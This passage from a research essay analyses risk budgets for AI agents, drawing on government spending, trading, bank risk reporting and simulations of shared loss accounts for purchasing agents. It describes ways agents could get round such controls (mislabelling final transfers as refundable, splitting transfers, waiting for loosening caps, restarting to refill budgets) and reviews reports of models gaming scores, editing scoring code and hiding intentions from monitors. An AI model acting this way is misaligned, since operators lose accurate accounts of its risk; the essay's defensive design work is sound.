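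In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues identified optimism as a different reason for overspending. They let five models work without a budget, then replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the model how much more it would need, or whether success within a given budget was impossible. The tasks included box-pushing puzzles, web search, software repair and a simulated warehouse where the agent spent money on stock over 24 weeks. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it.

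On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

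An agent with this kind of optimism could also do needless harm by continuing to take risks for a task it was never going to finish. But Lin and colleagues tested predictions on replayed runs, so they don't show how a model would have acted if it had been carrying the budget.

Neither paper shows whether a language model takes risks because it still has some permitted harm left. Tokens are an ordinary means of solving a task and using them hurts nobody, whereas permitted harm is usually a side effect, and models have also learned in training to avoid many kinds of it. A model that reads "you may still lose 6,000 dollars" might treat the sum as money to use or as a margin for accidents. To find out, researchers could offer a model the same small gain at the same risk while varying only the remaining budget and the number of steps left. No existing experiment has varied permitted harm in this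 way.

### People with expiring budgets

There is more evidence about people, and the closest case is government spending. Liebman and Mahoney's model has the same structure as the problem of the three offers, but with dollars instead of damage. An agency receives a yearly budget and must return whatever it doesn't use. In each half of the year, it learns how valuable spending is at that time, then decides how much to spend. It saves some money in the first half in case something important comes up, then spends the rest in the second half because returned money is worth nothing to it.

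The data fit the model. Liebman and Mahoney examined 14.6 million purchases by the US federal government between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the financial year accounted for 8.7% of the spending, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The surge was larger for building repairs, furniture, office equipment and computing, which are easy to buy at short notice.

They measured quality using 686 large computing projects worth 130 billion dollars. Each project had a score that combined the judgement of the agency's chief information officer with data on cost and delays. Projects that began in the last week of the budget year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. A late surge in spending alone would not show waste, because an agency that sensibly saves for emergencies will have money left in most years and might spend it well.

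The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because a government agency may also spend leftover money to keep Congress from cutting its next budget. An AI agent with a fixed limit lacks this incentive, but an operator who tightened the limit after every day on which the agent used little of it could create the incentive in an agent that learns across episodes.

### People who take risks after losses

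People sometimes take more risk after losses, when they have less room for it. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade who traded for their own accounts or their firms'. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to recover it. For the chance to break even, they bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those available shortly before.

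Fund managers can have a financial reason to take more risk when they are behind. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) describes how new money tends to flow to the fund with the best relative performance in the calendar year. A manager near the bottom in June therefore has little to lose if the rest of the year goes badly and much to gain if it goes very well. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility in the rest of the year by more than funds that were ahead. An article in strategy+business reports the same pattern over a 12-year period, with a much stronger effect in the last few years.

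These results don't show that a large remaining budget causes risk-taking. The Chicago traders took more risk after losses, when a shrinking budget would have allowed less. Both they and the fund managers had a target they wanted to reach by the end, such as breaking even or ranking highly.

An agent with a pass-or-fail reward has such a line too. Suppose the purchasing agent passes if it makes 1,000 dollars of profit in a day, and it has made 700 with one order left. A safe order would earn 200 dollars. A risky one would earn 400 dollars with a probability of 20% and otherwise lose 3,000. The risky order loses 2,320 dollars on average, but only that order gives the agent a chance of passing. If at least 3,000 dollars of the budget remains, the limit allows the risky order, but the agent's reason for taking it is to reach the profit target.

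Panageas and Westerfield gave the main counter-argument in *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?* (2009). Many hedge fund managers earn a share of any profit above the fund's high-water mark and don't pay for losses, which seems to give them a reason to gamble. Suppose the share is 20% and a fund is at its high-water mark of 100 dollars. If the manager makes a bet with equal chances of winning or losing 10 dollars, the expected fee is 1 dollar. If the bet is for 50 dollars, the expected fee is 5 dollars.

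That calculation treats the period as the manager's last. After losing 50 dollars, the fund has to double before the manager earns anything again, whereas after losing 10 it has to gain only 11%. Panageas and Westerfield showed that with an indefinite horizon, even a manager who doesn't mind risk will limit it, because large losses make future fees harder to earn.

The argument suggests that much of the excessive risk-taking comes from having a fixed end, rather than from the one-sided reward. An AI agent's episode has a definite end, and usually nothing it does in one episode affects what it earns in the next. The agent is therefore always in nearly the same position as a manager in the last period, unless somebody gives the remaining budget a value that lasts beyond the episode.

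### A risk limit that makes the worst losses larger

A limit can also change which risks people take. Banks and funds often use value-at-risk limits, which cap the probability of losing more than a stated amount. These limits are chance constraints, and they ignore how far a loss exceeds that amount.

Suppose an investor must keep the chance of losing more than $10,000 at or below 2%. Without the limit, the investor would lose $15,000 in a bad market and $20,000 in a crash.

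| Market | Probability | Loss without the limit | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 8% | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Crash | 2% | 20,000 | 40,000 |

To meet the limit, the investor spends 400 dollars, the fair price, on insurance that pays 5,000 dollars in a bad market. The investor raises the 400 dollars by selling insurance that pays the buyer 20,000 dollars in a crash. The portfolio now meets the limit and its average loss is still 1,600 dollars, but its worst loss has doubled.

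Basak and Shapiro showed in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) that when an investor's probability of a large loss is capped, the investor's best response can be to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst cases uninsured. The investor then loses more in those cases than an investor with no limit would. Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of the loss instead, which removes the incentive to push losses into the worst cases.

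Cuoco, He and Isaenko replied in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (2008) that the result depends on applying the limit only once, at the end of a fixed period. Firms recalculate a trader's risk frequently. In the example, once the market is clearly not normal, the probability of a crash rises from 2% to 20%, and the investor has to close the position. In their model, a trader whose limit is continually updated always takes less risk than a trader with no limit.

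The reply is convincing when losses build up gradually and the trader can get out along the way. It helps less with an agent whose worst losses come from a single action. If the purchasing agent deletes a table without checking the backup, there is no time to recalculate between the deletion and the loss. A designer who uses a probability budget for such an agent also needs to limit the size of each possible failure.

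### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy for needless harm is to penalize the agent for every unit of budget it uses, even while it is within the limit. In the example with three offers, a penalty of 0.3 per unit raises the thresholds from 0.625, 0.5 and 0 to about 0.65, 0.55 and 0.3. The agent then refuses the last offer if it is worth less than the damage.

| Rule | Average reward | Episodes with damage | Reward minus damage at 0.3 a unit |
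|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only | 0.695 | 100% | 0.395 |
| Limit and a price of 0.3 | 0.678 | 89% | 0.410 |
| Limit only, number of offers left hidden | 0.659 | 91% | 0.387 |

The price prevents 11% of the damage and reduces the reward by only 2.4%, because the agent gives up its least valuable offers. Hiding the number of offers left also stops the agent from accepting whatever it is offered at the end, since it can't tell when the end is. It then does best with a single threshold of about 0.46. But hiding the number prevents slightly less damage than the price does and reduces the reward by more than twice as much, because the agent can no longer be choosy early on either.

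Lamb and colleagues' Linear-Cost design penalizes an agent for using its budget, even when it stays within the limit. Its average gap to the best method was 3.8 percentage points, against 2.9 for Dual, so the penalty didn't greatly reduce the number of tasks solved. The comparison doesn't show how much of the budget use the penalty prevented was unnecessary.

Too large a penalty for using the budget makes an agent give up. Under Linear-Cost, an agent that uses its full budget earns 0.5 if it succeeds and loses 0.5 if it fails. If a task needs the whole budget and has a 40% chance of success, the agent does better by quitting at once.

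Rewarding the agent for budget it returns has the same effect as a penalty per unit of risk while the balance is positive. Each returned unit earns a reward of 0.3, so an agent that uses a unit forgoes 0.3. After a breach, the agent has no budget left to return, so doing more harm doesn't reduce its reward, whereas a per-unit penalty would still apply.

Governments reward agencies for leaving budget unspent by letting them keep it for the next year. The US Department of Justice can keep unspent money from its computing budget, and Liebman and Mahoney found a much smaller year-end surge in spending there and no drop in quality. They caution that the quality result comes from one agency and a small number of contracts.

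In their model, letting agencies carry money over would be worth up to 13% of the budget, and a three-month window would bring almost three-quarters of that gain. The gain disappears if Congress cuts the next budget by whatever the agency saved. Carrying over permission to do harm is more dangerous than carrying over money, because an agent could save up that permission and cause one large loss. A designer can avoid this by rewarding the agent for unused budget it returns.

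Caps on each step limit how much an agent can risk late in an episode, but how much they limit it depends on how the designer calculates them. Tomashevskiy divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, so whenever an agent uses less than its cap, the next cap is higher. If the purchasing agent has a limit of 10,000 dollars and 20 steps, and loses 100 dollars at each step, its cap rises from 500 dollars at the first step to 8,100 dollars at the last.

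| Step | Remaining budget | Cap for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 11 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 16 | 8,500 | 1,700 |
| 19 | 8,200 | 4,100 |
| 20 | 8,100 | 8,100 |

The cap is loosest at the end of the episode, when unspent budget is about to become worthless. It forbids the custom-made part, which has a worst-case loss of 4,000 dollars, until step 19. An agent that learned this pattern could wait and take the risk then.

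Tomashevskiy's shield also tightens the cap in heavy traffic, but that doesn't reverse the trend. If traffic halved the cap at every step and the agent always used all it was allowed, the cap would still rise from 250 to about 1,250 by the last step, because the unused half would keep adding to the balance. The driving policy in the experiments was trained without the shield, so it couldn't have learned to exploit this, but an agent trained with the shield might.

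A designer can prevent the loosening by letting the cap fall but never rise. In this example, the cap would stay at 500 dollars throughout, and the total could not exceed 10,000 dollars. But the agent could never buy the custom-made part, however valuable it was. A cap also restricts valuable and trivial risks of the same size equally, so it works best alongside a price on risk.

Hiding the balance is the least reliable of these remedies. It reduced harm on the double pendulum, but only because the agent couldn't work out its balance and avoided risking the penalty for going over. A language-model agent can usually add up its losses from its own history. If an outside system blocks actions that don't fit the budget, the agent can also learn from the refusals. For example, an agent that sees a 4,000-dollar order refused and a 3,000-dollar one approved can estimate how much it has left.

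## Who should keep the account, and how can the charges be distorted?

An agent can plan around its remaining risk budget only if it has access to the balance, which is why Sootla and colleagues' double-pendulum agent did worse when they withheld it. On this view, the agent should keep its own account.

The opposing view is that a trusted system outside the agent should price and record every action, because an agent that can influence its charges gains by making them look small. At the purchasing agent's shadow price of 3, recording an expected loss of 400 dollars as 300 would free 100 dollars of budget and earn another 300 dollars. If an auditor caught one false entry in ten, the penalty would have to be worth at least 30 dollars for each dollar hidden to remove the gain from cheating. The incentive to cheat grows as the budget becomes scarcer. If the agent's average limit were below 100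 dollars a day instead of 300, the shadow price would be 9 and the penalty would have to be three times as large.

The question of who should keep the account hardly comes up in research on simulated robots, because the simulator calculates every safety cost. A deployed purchasing agent has no simulator, so someone has to estimate how much an order might lose before anyone knows the outcome. The agent may know the most about the order, since it chose the supplier and negotiated the terms.

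### How the irreversibility budget works

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler designed their irreversibility budget for many agents that work for one owner. Every order has to pass through a trusted program between the agents and the outside world.

The program first works out what type of action the agent is proposing. It looks up the tool that the agent is calling and the service that would receive the request, rather than relying on the agent's description. If several types could match, it uses the one with the highest risk charge.

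Next, it sets the charge. Let $L$ be the unrecoverable loss from the action. The charge is the smallest amount that covers $L$ with probability $\gamma$:

$$c_\gamma = \min\{x : \mathbb{P}[L \le x] \ge \gamma\}$$

With $\gamma$ at 95%, this gives the simulation's charge of 52% of an order's price.

The program then checks this charge against the accounts of the agent, the workflow it is part of, and the owner. Suppose the agent has $10,000 left, the workflow has $30,000 and the owner has $6,000. The charge fits within the first two balances but exceeds the third, so the program refuses the order.

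If all three accounts have room, the program reserves the charge in all of them at once before the agent acts. Without this step, two agents could see the same $10,000 and both spend it. The reservation becomes a lasting charge when the order goes through. If the agent cancels the order or the firm recovers its money, the program releases the reservation.

Like other value-at-risk limits, the charge ignores sufficiently unlikely losses, which is a serious flaw when losses are all-or-nothing. The unchecked table deletion has a 99% chance of costing nothing, so its charge is zero. If a hundred agents each deleted a different table, the firm would have a 63% chance of losing at least 50,000 dollars, but its account would show no charges.

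Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use value at risk because operators know it and simulating it takes little compute. They note that expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, behaves better when risks are added together. For the deletion, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 10,000 dollars, the purchasing agent's entire daily limit.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

In the simulation, 50 purchasing agents work for a firm that will accept $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. Normally the agents propose about 24 orders a day in total. Then a supplier's price alert briefly makes each agent a hundred times more likely to buy, which adds about 125 orders.

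When the firm only checked each order separately, it went over its limit in all 300 runs, and its losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a shared account, it never went over, and its losses averaged 0.48 times the limit. Average losses were this far below the limit because the 52% charge is about twice the average loss of 25%, so the account is full when the expected loss is only about half the limit.

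With separate checks, losses rose from 2.4 times the firm's limit with 50 agents to 48 times with 1,000. This increase follows from the set-up, because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler multiplied the number of agents by 20 while keeping the limit at 250,000 dollars. By the same arithmetic, ten agents with separate checks stayed within the limit. The result still illustrates a real danger for a firm that keeps adding agents.

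Simpler controls have their own problems. If the firm divided its limit equally, each agent would have 5,000 dollars, too little to cover the 7,800-dollar charge for a typical order of 15,000. A circuit breaker, which stops all buying once observed losses reach the limit, held losses to 1.03 times the limit when it received loss data instantly. When the data arrived 50 steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders.

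The shared account also blocked a lot of business. Average losses fell from 2.4 to 0.48 times the limit, which implies that only about a fifth of the proposed order value went through. All routine orders before the alert succeeded, but only 14% of orders during the rush did, and routine orders after the rush had to wait for a refill.

The workflow accounts help contain this. When one workflow misbehaved and the firm had a single account, a well-behaved workflow could complete just 48% of its activity. When each workflow had its own limit of 60% of the firm's budget, the figure rose to 89%.

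### Splitting, false labels and low charges

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then broke the assumptions behind the charges. The table shows how the shared account performed.

| What goes wrong | Runs over the limit | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | Average loss is 48% of the limit |
| Attackers split a 1.5-million-dollar transfer into small ones | 0% | 459,000 dollars gets through |
| Attackers label final transfers as refundable | 77% | About 1 million dollars gets through |
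| Charges are half the true figure | 32% | |
| A shared cause makes losses larger during the rush | 59% | |

Attackers can get around separate checks by splitting a large transfer. With a cap of 50,000 dollars per transfer, they got the full 1.5 million dollars through in 30 transfers of 50,000. Under the shared account they gained nothing by splitting, because the charge is proportional to the amount, so 30 small transfers have the same total charge as one large one.

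A running total can still miss what a series of actions means. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same recipient. One such transfer is normal, but five in a row suggest that somebody is trying to stay below a reporting threshold. The account would charge for 24,000 dollars without detecting the fraud.

False labels do more damage because the charge depends on the type of action, so a dishonest agent can gain by calling a final transfer refundable. The firm still has a good reason to charge by type. In a mix of refundable and final orders, doing so let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value, since refundable orders used little of the budget. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler made the types more alike, the advantage fell to 1.2 times. A firm whose actions all carry similar risks may therefore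 do better with a single rate, which nobody can lower by changing a label.

When every charge is half the true figure, an order's charge is 26% of its price and the account allows about 960,000 dollars of orders. Their average loss is 240,000 dollars, just under the limit, so whether a run goes over depends on chance. Doubling the budget while keeping the correct charges should have the same effect, and in that test 33% of runs went over. The 95% charges are about twice the average loss, so halving them removes the safety margin. At a third of the true figure, the average loss would be about 360,000 dollars and nearly every run would go over.

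Charges that are too low are hard to notice because the agents' orders are approved, the balance stays within the limit and the records look normal until losses occur. Charges that are too high cause refusals straight away, and someone waiting for a machine part will complain. When the charges were four times the true figure, only 5% of the proposed order value was approved. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that charges should err on the high side, since a scheduler can see and correct that kind of error.

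Over time, though, this difference could push charges down. People complain about high charges and ask for a review, but nobody complains about low ones. If the firm lowers a charge after each complaint and raises one only after a large loss, its charges will drift down during any long period without such a loss.

### Losses that share a cause

In the last row of the table, the event that makes all the agents buy also makes their orders harder to recover. The average loss rises from 25% to 75% of an order's price, while the charge stays at 52%. A run can then be expected to exceed the limit when more than about 54% of its approved order value comes from the rush.

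Mohammadi and Bindschaedler attribute this failure to charges that treat losses as independent, but the shared cause also makes the typical loss larger than the charge. Correlation alone does not explain why the figure is as high as 59%. Suppose every order on a given day lost the same fraction of its price, so the losses were perfectly correlated. If that fraction exceeded 52% on only one day in twenty, the firm would go over its limit on at most one day in twenty, as intended. A designer who handled the correlation but kept the old estimate of the average loss would still have this problem.

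Raising the charges during the 50-step rush works only if the system reacts almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still went over the limit, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting. The agents propose about 2.5 orders a step during the rush, so in ten steps they propose about 25, with charges of roughly 200,000 dollars. They have therefore used most of the budget before the charges rise.

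To find out whether real agents act together in this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Agents with the same task tended to take the same external actions, but the task often requires those actions. A better test used agents that had different tasks but met the same planted malicious instruction. On average, 84% of them then took the same external action. This supports the idea that one event can set off many agents at once, but it doesn't show that the resulting losses would also be larger than usual.

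### A limit on charges and a limit on losses

Let $\hat{c}_i$ be the recorded charge for action $i$ and $L_i$ the loss that it really causes. The account ensures that the charges add up to no more than the limit $B$. The total loss is then

$$\sum_i L_i = \sum_i \hat{c}_i + \sum_i (L_i - \hat{c}_i) \le B + \sum_i (L_i - \hat{c}_i)$$

The firm can go over its limit only by the amount by which losses exceed charges in total.

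Software can guarantee the limit on charges if it knows which agent is acting, keeps one consistent balance and counts each reservation once. The limit on real losses also requires accurate prices, which careful bookkeeping can't supply. If every approved order came from the rush, the account would show charges of 250,000 dollars while the expected loss was about 360,000. The recorded charges would satisfy an almost-sure constraint, but the firm would still expect to lose more than it had agreed to risk.

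Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call accurate pricing the central open problem. Their simulation doesn't address it, because they generated the losses themselves and so knew the correct charges. They also didn't test the account with live agents.

### How banks measure their own risk

Banks have kept such accounts for decades, often setting the charges themselves. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described one case in its 2013 report on JPMorgan's "whale trades". In January 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office was building a very large position in credit derivatives. It exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Analysts had concluded that the existing model overstated the risk, and at the end of the month the bank switched to a new one.

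The new model cut the office's measured risk by about half, which ended the breach and left room for more trades. The bank later found that the model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and it returned to the old model in May. The trades cost the bank about 6.2 billion dollars, according to *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017).

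To test whether banks do this systematically, Begley and colleagues collected data on large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Each bank estimates a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators use this estimate to decide how much capital the bank must hold, so a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. If a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed them about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky its trades are.

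Banks' losses exceeded their own estimates an average of 0.54 times a quarter over the whole sample, which seems acceptable, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. The unexpected financial crisis presumably caused some of that rise. To separate its effect from deliberate under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its own estimate 1.17 more times in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

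Begley and colleagues use a threshold in the rules to test whether weak banks were under-reporting risk or simply had worse models. A bank with five or more of these excess losses in a year moves from a "green" zone to a "yellow" one and faces closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank that has just crossed the line already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from further under-reporting. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change so sharply between four and five excess losses, so incentives are the more likely explanation.

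Banks can lower their risk estimates without making false entries, because the rules leave many modelling choices to them. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data a bank uses. They also found that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods.

An agent with little budget left is in a similar position to a bank with little capital. The agent might describe an order in the most favourable terms or use the most optimistic of several loss estimates, and each choice could look reasonable by itself. The comparison is only suggestive, since banks have managers who understand the rules and stand to gain from them.

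### Do AI models distort the measures that judge them?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for out-of-scope or rule-breaking actions in its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat some of the time. When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that they meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules. A sincere mistake about what is allowed is just as damaging to an account that depends on the agent's own reports.

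*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) surveys similar findings from 2025 and 2026. In one 2025 test by the evaluator METR, a model gamed the scoring in 80% of runs. With various requests for honest work added, the rate ranged from 70% to 95%, so telling an agent to record its charges honestly may not achieve much. The behaviour also occurs in real coding sessions. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of such sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken oversight, and classed nearly 2% of them as severe.

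Agents seem more likely to game their scoring when a task is hard. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in about 80% of attempts at one hard programming task. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models game scoring more often. An agent that has nearly used up its risk budget also faces a harder task, because it has fewer options left.

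Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, come closest to addressing who should keep the account. They asked agents to improve machine-learning models, and in some conditions the agents could edit the code that calculated their score. The agents changed that code in half of the episodes. When trusted code that the agents couldn't edit calculated the score, the inflated results disappeared, but the median episode took 25% to 31% longer.

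The 50% rate is weak evidence about agents in general. Both language models were small by current standards, and Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring code as an attempt, even if the agent had an innocent reason for it. The rate was exactly one half for both models, which could mean that one of the two agent designs always edited the code and the other never did. The remedy was also guaranteed to work, because the experiment replaced the agent's score with the trusted one.

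In a separate test with scripted attacks, protecting the scoring code stopped one kind of attack completely, but another kind, which used test data the agent wasn't supposed to see, still worked every time. Only protecting both the code and the data stopped all the attacks. Likewise, a tamper-proof risk balance would be of little use if an agent could influence the information used to set the charges.

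None of these studies gave a model both a limit on harm and a chance to distort its charges, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. The results might not carry over, because training rewards models for high scores, whereas a risk balance may have no connection to anything they were rewarded for. But if a low balance prevents an agent from finishing its task, the agent may treat the balance as another obstacle to get around.

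Researchers could test this by asking agents with plenty of budget and agents with very little to estimate the possible loss from the same orders, then comparing their answers with trusted estimates. If the agents with little budget gave lower estimates than the others, they would be behaving like the banks.

### What outside pricing can and can't do

The evidence favours keeping the balance and the amount charged for each action out of the agent's control. The accounting itself takes little time. In a test on one computer, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second, though a real system would also have to save each entry and coordinate between machines.

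Setting the right risk charge is harder, because the outside program may not know what the agent knows. If the agent has agreed by email that a deposit is non-refundable, a program that sees only the payment may apply the ordinary charge. The firm also has to trust everyone who writes the list of charges, maintains the tools or runs the service that calculates the charges.

Even if the account is secure, an agent can choose the actions whose charges most understate their risk. The same selection problem can undermine Wang's certificates. If the charges for some order types are half the true risk, an agent with a budget of 10,000 dollars can use those orders to take on 20,000 dollars of true risk without altering an entry or lying.

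### Checking charges against real losses

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose finding bad charges by comparing them with settlement records, which show how much money the firm recovered. For ordinary orders, this should work quickly. Losses exceed the charge on 5% of orders if the charges are correct, and on about 42% if the charges are half what they should be. Out of 32 typical orders, enough to fill the firm's account once, the auditor would expect about two excess losses in the first case and 13 in the second.

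Rare disasters are much harder to audit. Suppose the charge for an unchecked deletion is based on a failure rate of 1 in 200, but the true rate is 1 in 100. An auditor would need well over a thousand deletions to tell the difference reliably, and by then the firm would probably have lost a dozen or more tables.

An audit also has to examine the agent's logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes this point about tests that report only whether an agent passed. It cites customer-service agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Researchers found these errors by reading the logs. The firm should keep its agent's logs where the agent can't change them. METR (2026) includes erasing evidence among the deceptive behaviours it looks for when it rates incidents involving AI agents.

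Audits deter banks at least partly because a bank that under-reports its risk today may need more capital next year. An agent faces no such consequence once its episode has ended, so a later audit can correct the list of charges but gives the agent no reason to be honest. A developer could penalize under-reporting during training, but that has risks too. Rogero describes research in which developers included monitors of a model's written reasoning in its training signal, and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

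### Adding a margin

A firm that can't trust its prices can add a margin. Marín and Chaudhary would allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $S(x)$ is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, $\hat{B}(x)$ is an estimated upper bound on risks that nobody can observe directly, and $\varepsilon$ is an extra margin. The bound covers changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups and patterns that appear only over several actions. Each check may make the decision stricter but never more lenient, so an attacker can't use one check to undo another.

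Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet measured how well this works, and the margin is only as good as the estimate of what is missing. Their scoring also seems to work against their stated preference for caution. The component that adjusts thresholds loses 2 points for a false alarm and 1 for a missed problem, which should lead it to raise fewer alarms.

For purchases, a simpler margin is to charge the full price of each order, provided the firm can't lose more than that price. The account would then have room for 250,000 dollars of orders instead of about 480,000, but false claims about refunds and sudden falls in recovery could no longer push losses over the limit. A firm that worries about either problem might reasonably accept the smaller volume of orders. This method doesn't work for a deleted database or a leaked customer file, because neither has a price that caps the damage.

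### Letting the agent see the account

The two positions are partly compatible, because a trusted program can show the agent its balance without letting the agent change it. This keeps most of the benefit for planning and prevents the most direct form of cheating, in which the agent edits its own balance.

An agent that can't see the account may cause losses by starting things it can't finish. Suppose it pays a non-refundable deposit of 4,000 dollars on a machine, and the program then blocks the final payment because the budget is too low. The firm loses the deposit. If the agent had seen the balance, it could have chosen a cheaper machine.

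An agent that can see the balance may still be unable to make the second payment, because other agents may use up the firm's account after the first. The agent could ask the program to reserve the charge for the whole purchase before it pays the deposit. But agents could then reserve budget for plans they never carry out, and an attacker could do so deliberately to stop everyone else from working. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest letting reservations expire and capping each agent's share. In their simulation, capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount attackers could move from 459,000 to 200,000 dollars. With a limit of 250,000 dollars, that cap is 12,500 dollars, so an honest agent couldn't place any order above about 24,000 dollars.

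Visible charges also make it easier for an agent to find the ones that are too low. A firm could show the balance and hide the list of charges, but an agent that sees its balance before and after each order can work out the charge by subtraction. To prevent this, the firm would have to hide both, and then the agent couldn't plan. Showing the balance is probably worth the risk if the charges are reasonably accurate. If they aren't, hiding it will only slow the agent's search for low charges, since the agent can also learn from refusals which actions are allowed.

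## When should a spent budget be refilled?

A reset is any event that restores some or all of a spent budget. Each reset raises the total harm that the agent may do, even when every charge to the budget is accurate.

### How risk adds up over resets

Suppose the firm allows its purchasing agent a 1% chance of disaster in each episode and restores the full 1% before the next one. If the agent uses the whole allowance every time and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in $N$ episodes is

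$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^N$$

If an agent's budget is refilled to allow a 1% chance of disaster in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% after 10 episodes and 63% after 100. To keep the chance over 100 episodes at 1%, a firm could allow only about 0.01% in each. If the episodes aren't independent, the chance after 100 could range from 1%, when a shared cause makes disaster happen in all of them or none, to 100%, when no two disasters ever happen in the same run of 100. Limits on losses simply add up, so 100 budgets of 10,000 dollars allow losses of up to a million dollars.

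Risk can build up in the same way within one episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at every step the planner makes a new plan with a total risk of at most 1%. If each plan takes its whole 1% at the next step, every plan obeys the limit, but the chance of disaster over the episode is again 63%. Ho and colleagues avoid this by making each new plan fit within what is left of the original limit.

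### Six rules for one agent

Suppose the purchasing agent works every day of the year, each day is an episode, and the firm gives the agent a starting budget of 10,000 dollars. The table compares six rules for refilling that budget.

| Refill rule | Most it can lose in two days | Most it can lose in 52 weeks | If it loses everything on a Monday, it can take risks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never |
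| Every episode | 20,000 | 3,640,000 | On Tuesday |
| Every Monday | 20,000 | 520,000 | The next Monday |
| Rolling seven days | 10,000 | 520,000 | The next Monday |
| After gains, dollar for dollar | 10,000 plus profits | 10,000 plus profits | After its next profit |
| When a person approves | 10,000 plus approved refills | 10,000 plus approved refills | After approval |

If a weekly budget of 10,000 dollars refills every Monday, the agent can lose 10,000 dollars on Sunday evening and another 10,000 on Monday morning. Any fixed window lets the agent spend up to twice the limit just before and after a refill. Under a rolling window, the balance is the limit minus all charges from the last seven days, so each charge returns to the balance a week later. Charges in any seven-day period then cannot exceed 10,000 dollars. A rolling window also avoids having all unspent budget expire on one date,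 the kind of deadline that causes the year-end spending rush in government agencies.

The firm has to keep a dated list of charges to run a rolling window. A simpler design adds a seventh of the limit each day, up to a ceiling of 10,000 dollars, and stores only the current balance. But an agent that starts with a full balance could then lose about 18,600 dollars in seven days.

Over a year, the rolling window allows as much harm as the Monday refill. An agent that loses 1,400 dollars every day never exceeds its weekly limit but loses 511,000 dollars in a year.

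Refilling after gains has a different weakness. An agent with an empty budget may be unable to place any order that could earn a profit, so it stays stuck, like the insured portfolio that ends up entirely in cash.

### What counts as a new episode

If the budget refills every episode, its strictness depends on how an episode is defined. An agent that can end one run and start another can refill its own budget. Suppose an agent has lost its firm 9,000 dollars by noon and then restarts after a software crash. The restart doesn't recover the money, so it would make no sense to refill the budget.

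The account should therefore belong to whoever bears the loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose an account held by the owner. A restart may create a new agent, but the owner's balance stays the same until a separate budget authority refills it.

Memory between runs makes it less clear where one episode ends and the next begins. Suppose an agent has a daily budget of 10,000 dollars, and a fraudulent supplier wants it to pay 50,000 dollars in five equal daily instalments. Each instalment fits within the budget. If the agent starts afresh each morning, the supplier has to persuade it five times, but if it keeps notes, persuading it once may be enough. Runs that carry out one plan should share one budget, even if the software treats them as separate sessions.

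Permissions can also outlast an episode. Wang requires that a temporary permission's risk certificate cover every use of the permission and every later effect, unless the governor makes a new decision at each use. Without that rule, an agent could save a database password in its notes on Monday and use it on Tuesday, when Monday's charge no longer appears in the balance.

Copying an agent can also copy its budget. If an agent with a 5% budget starts four helpers and each receives the full 5%, the five agents together have a 23% chance of causing a disaster, assuming that they use their budgets and fail independently. If each helper then starts four more in the same way, there are 21 agents and the chance is 66%. Wang prevents this with a condition on every agent $v$ that passes budget to its children $u$:

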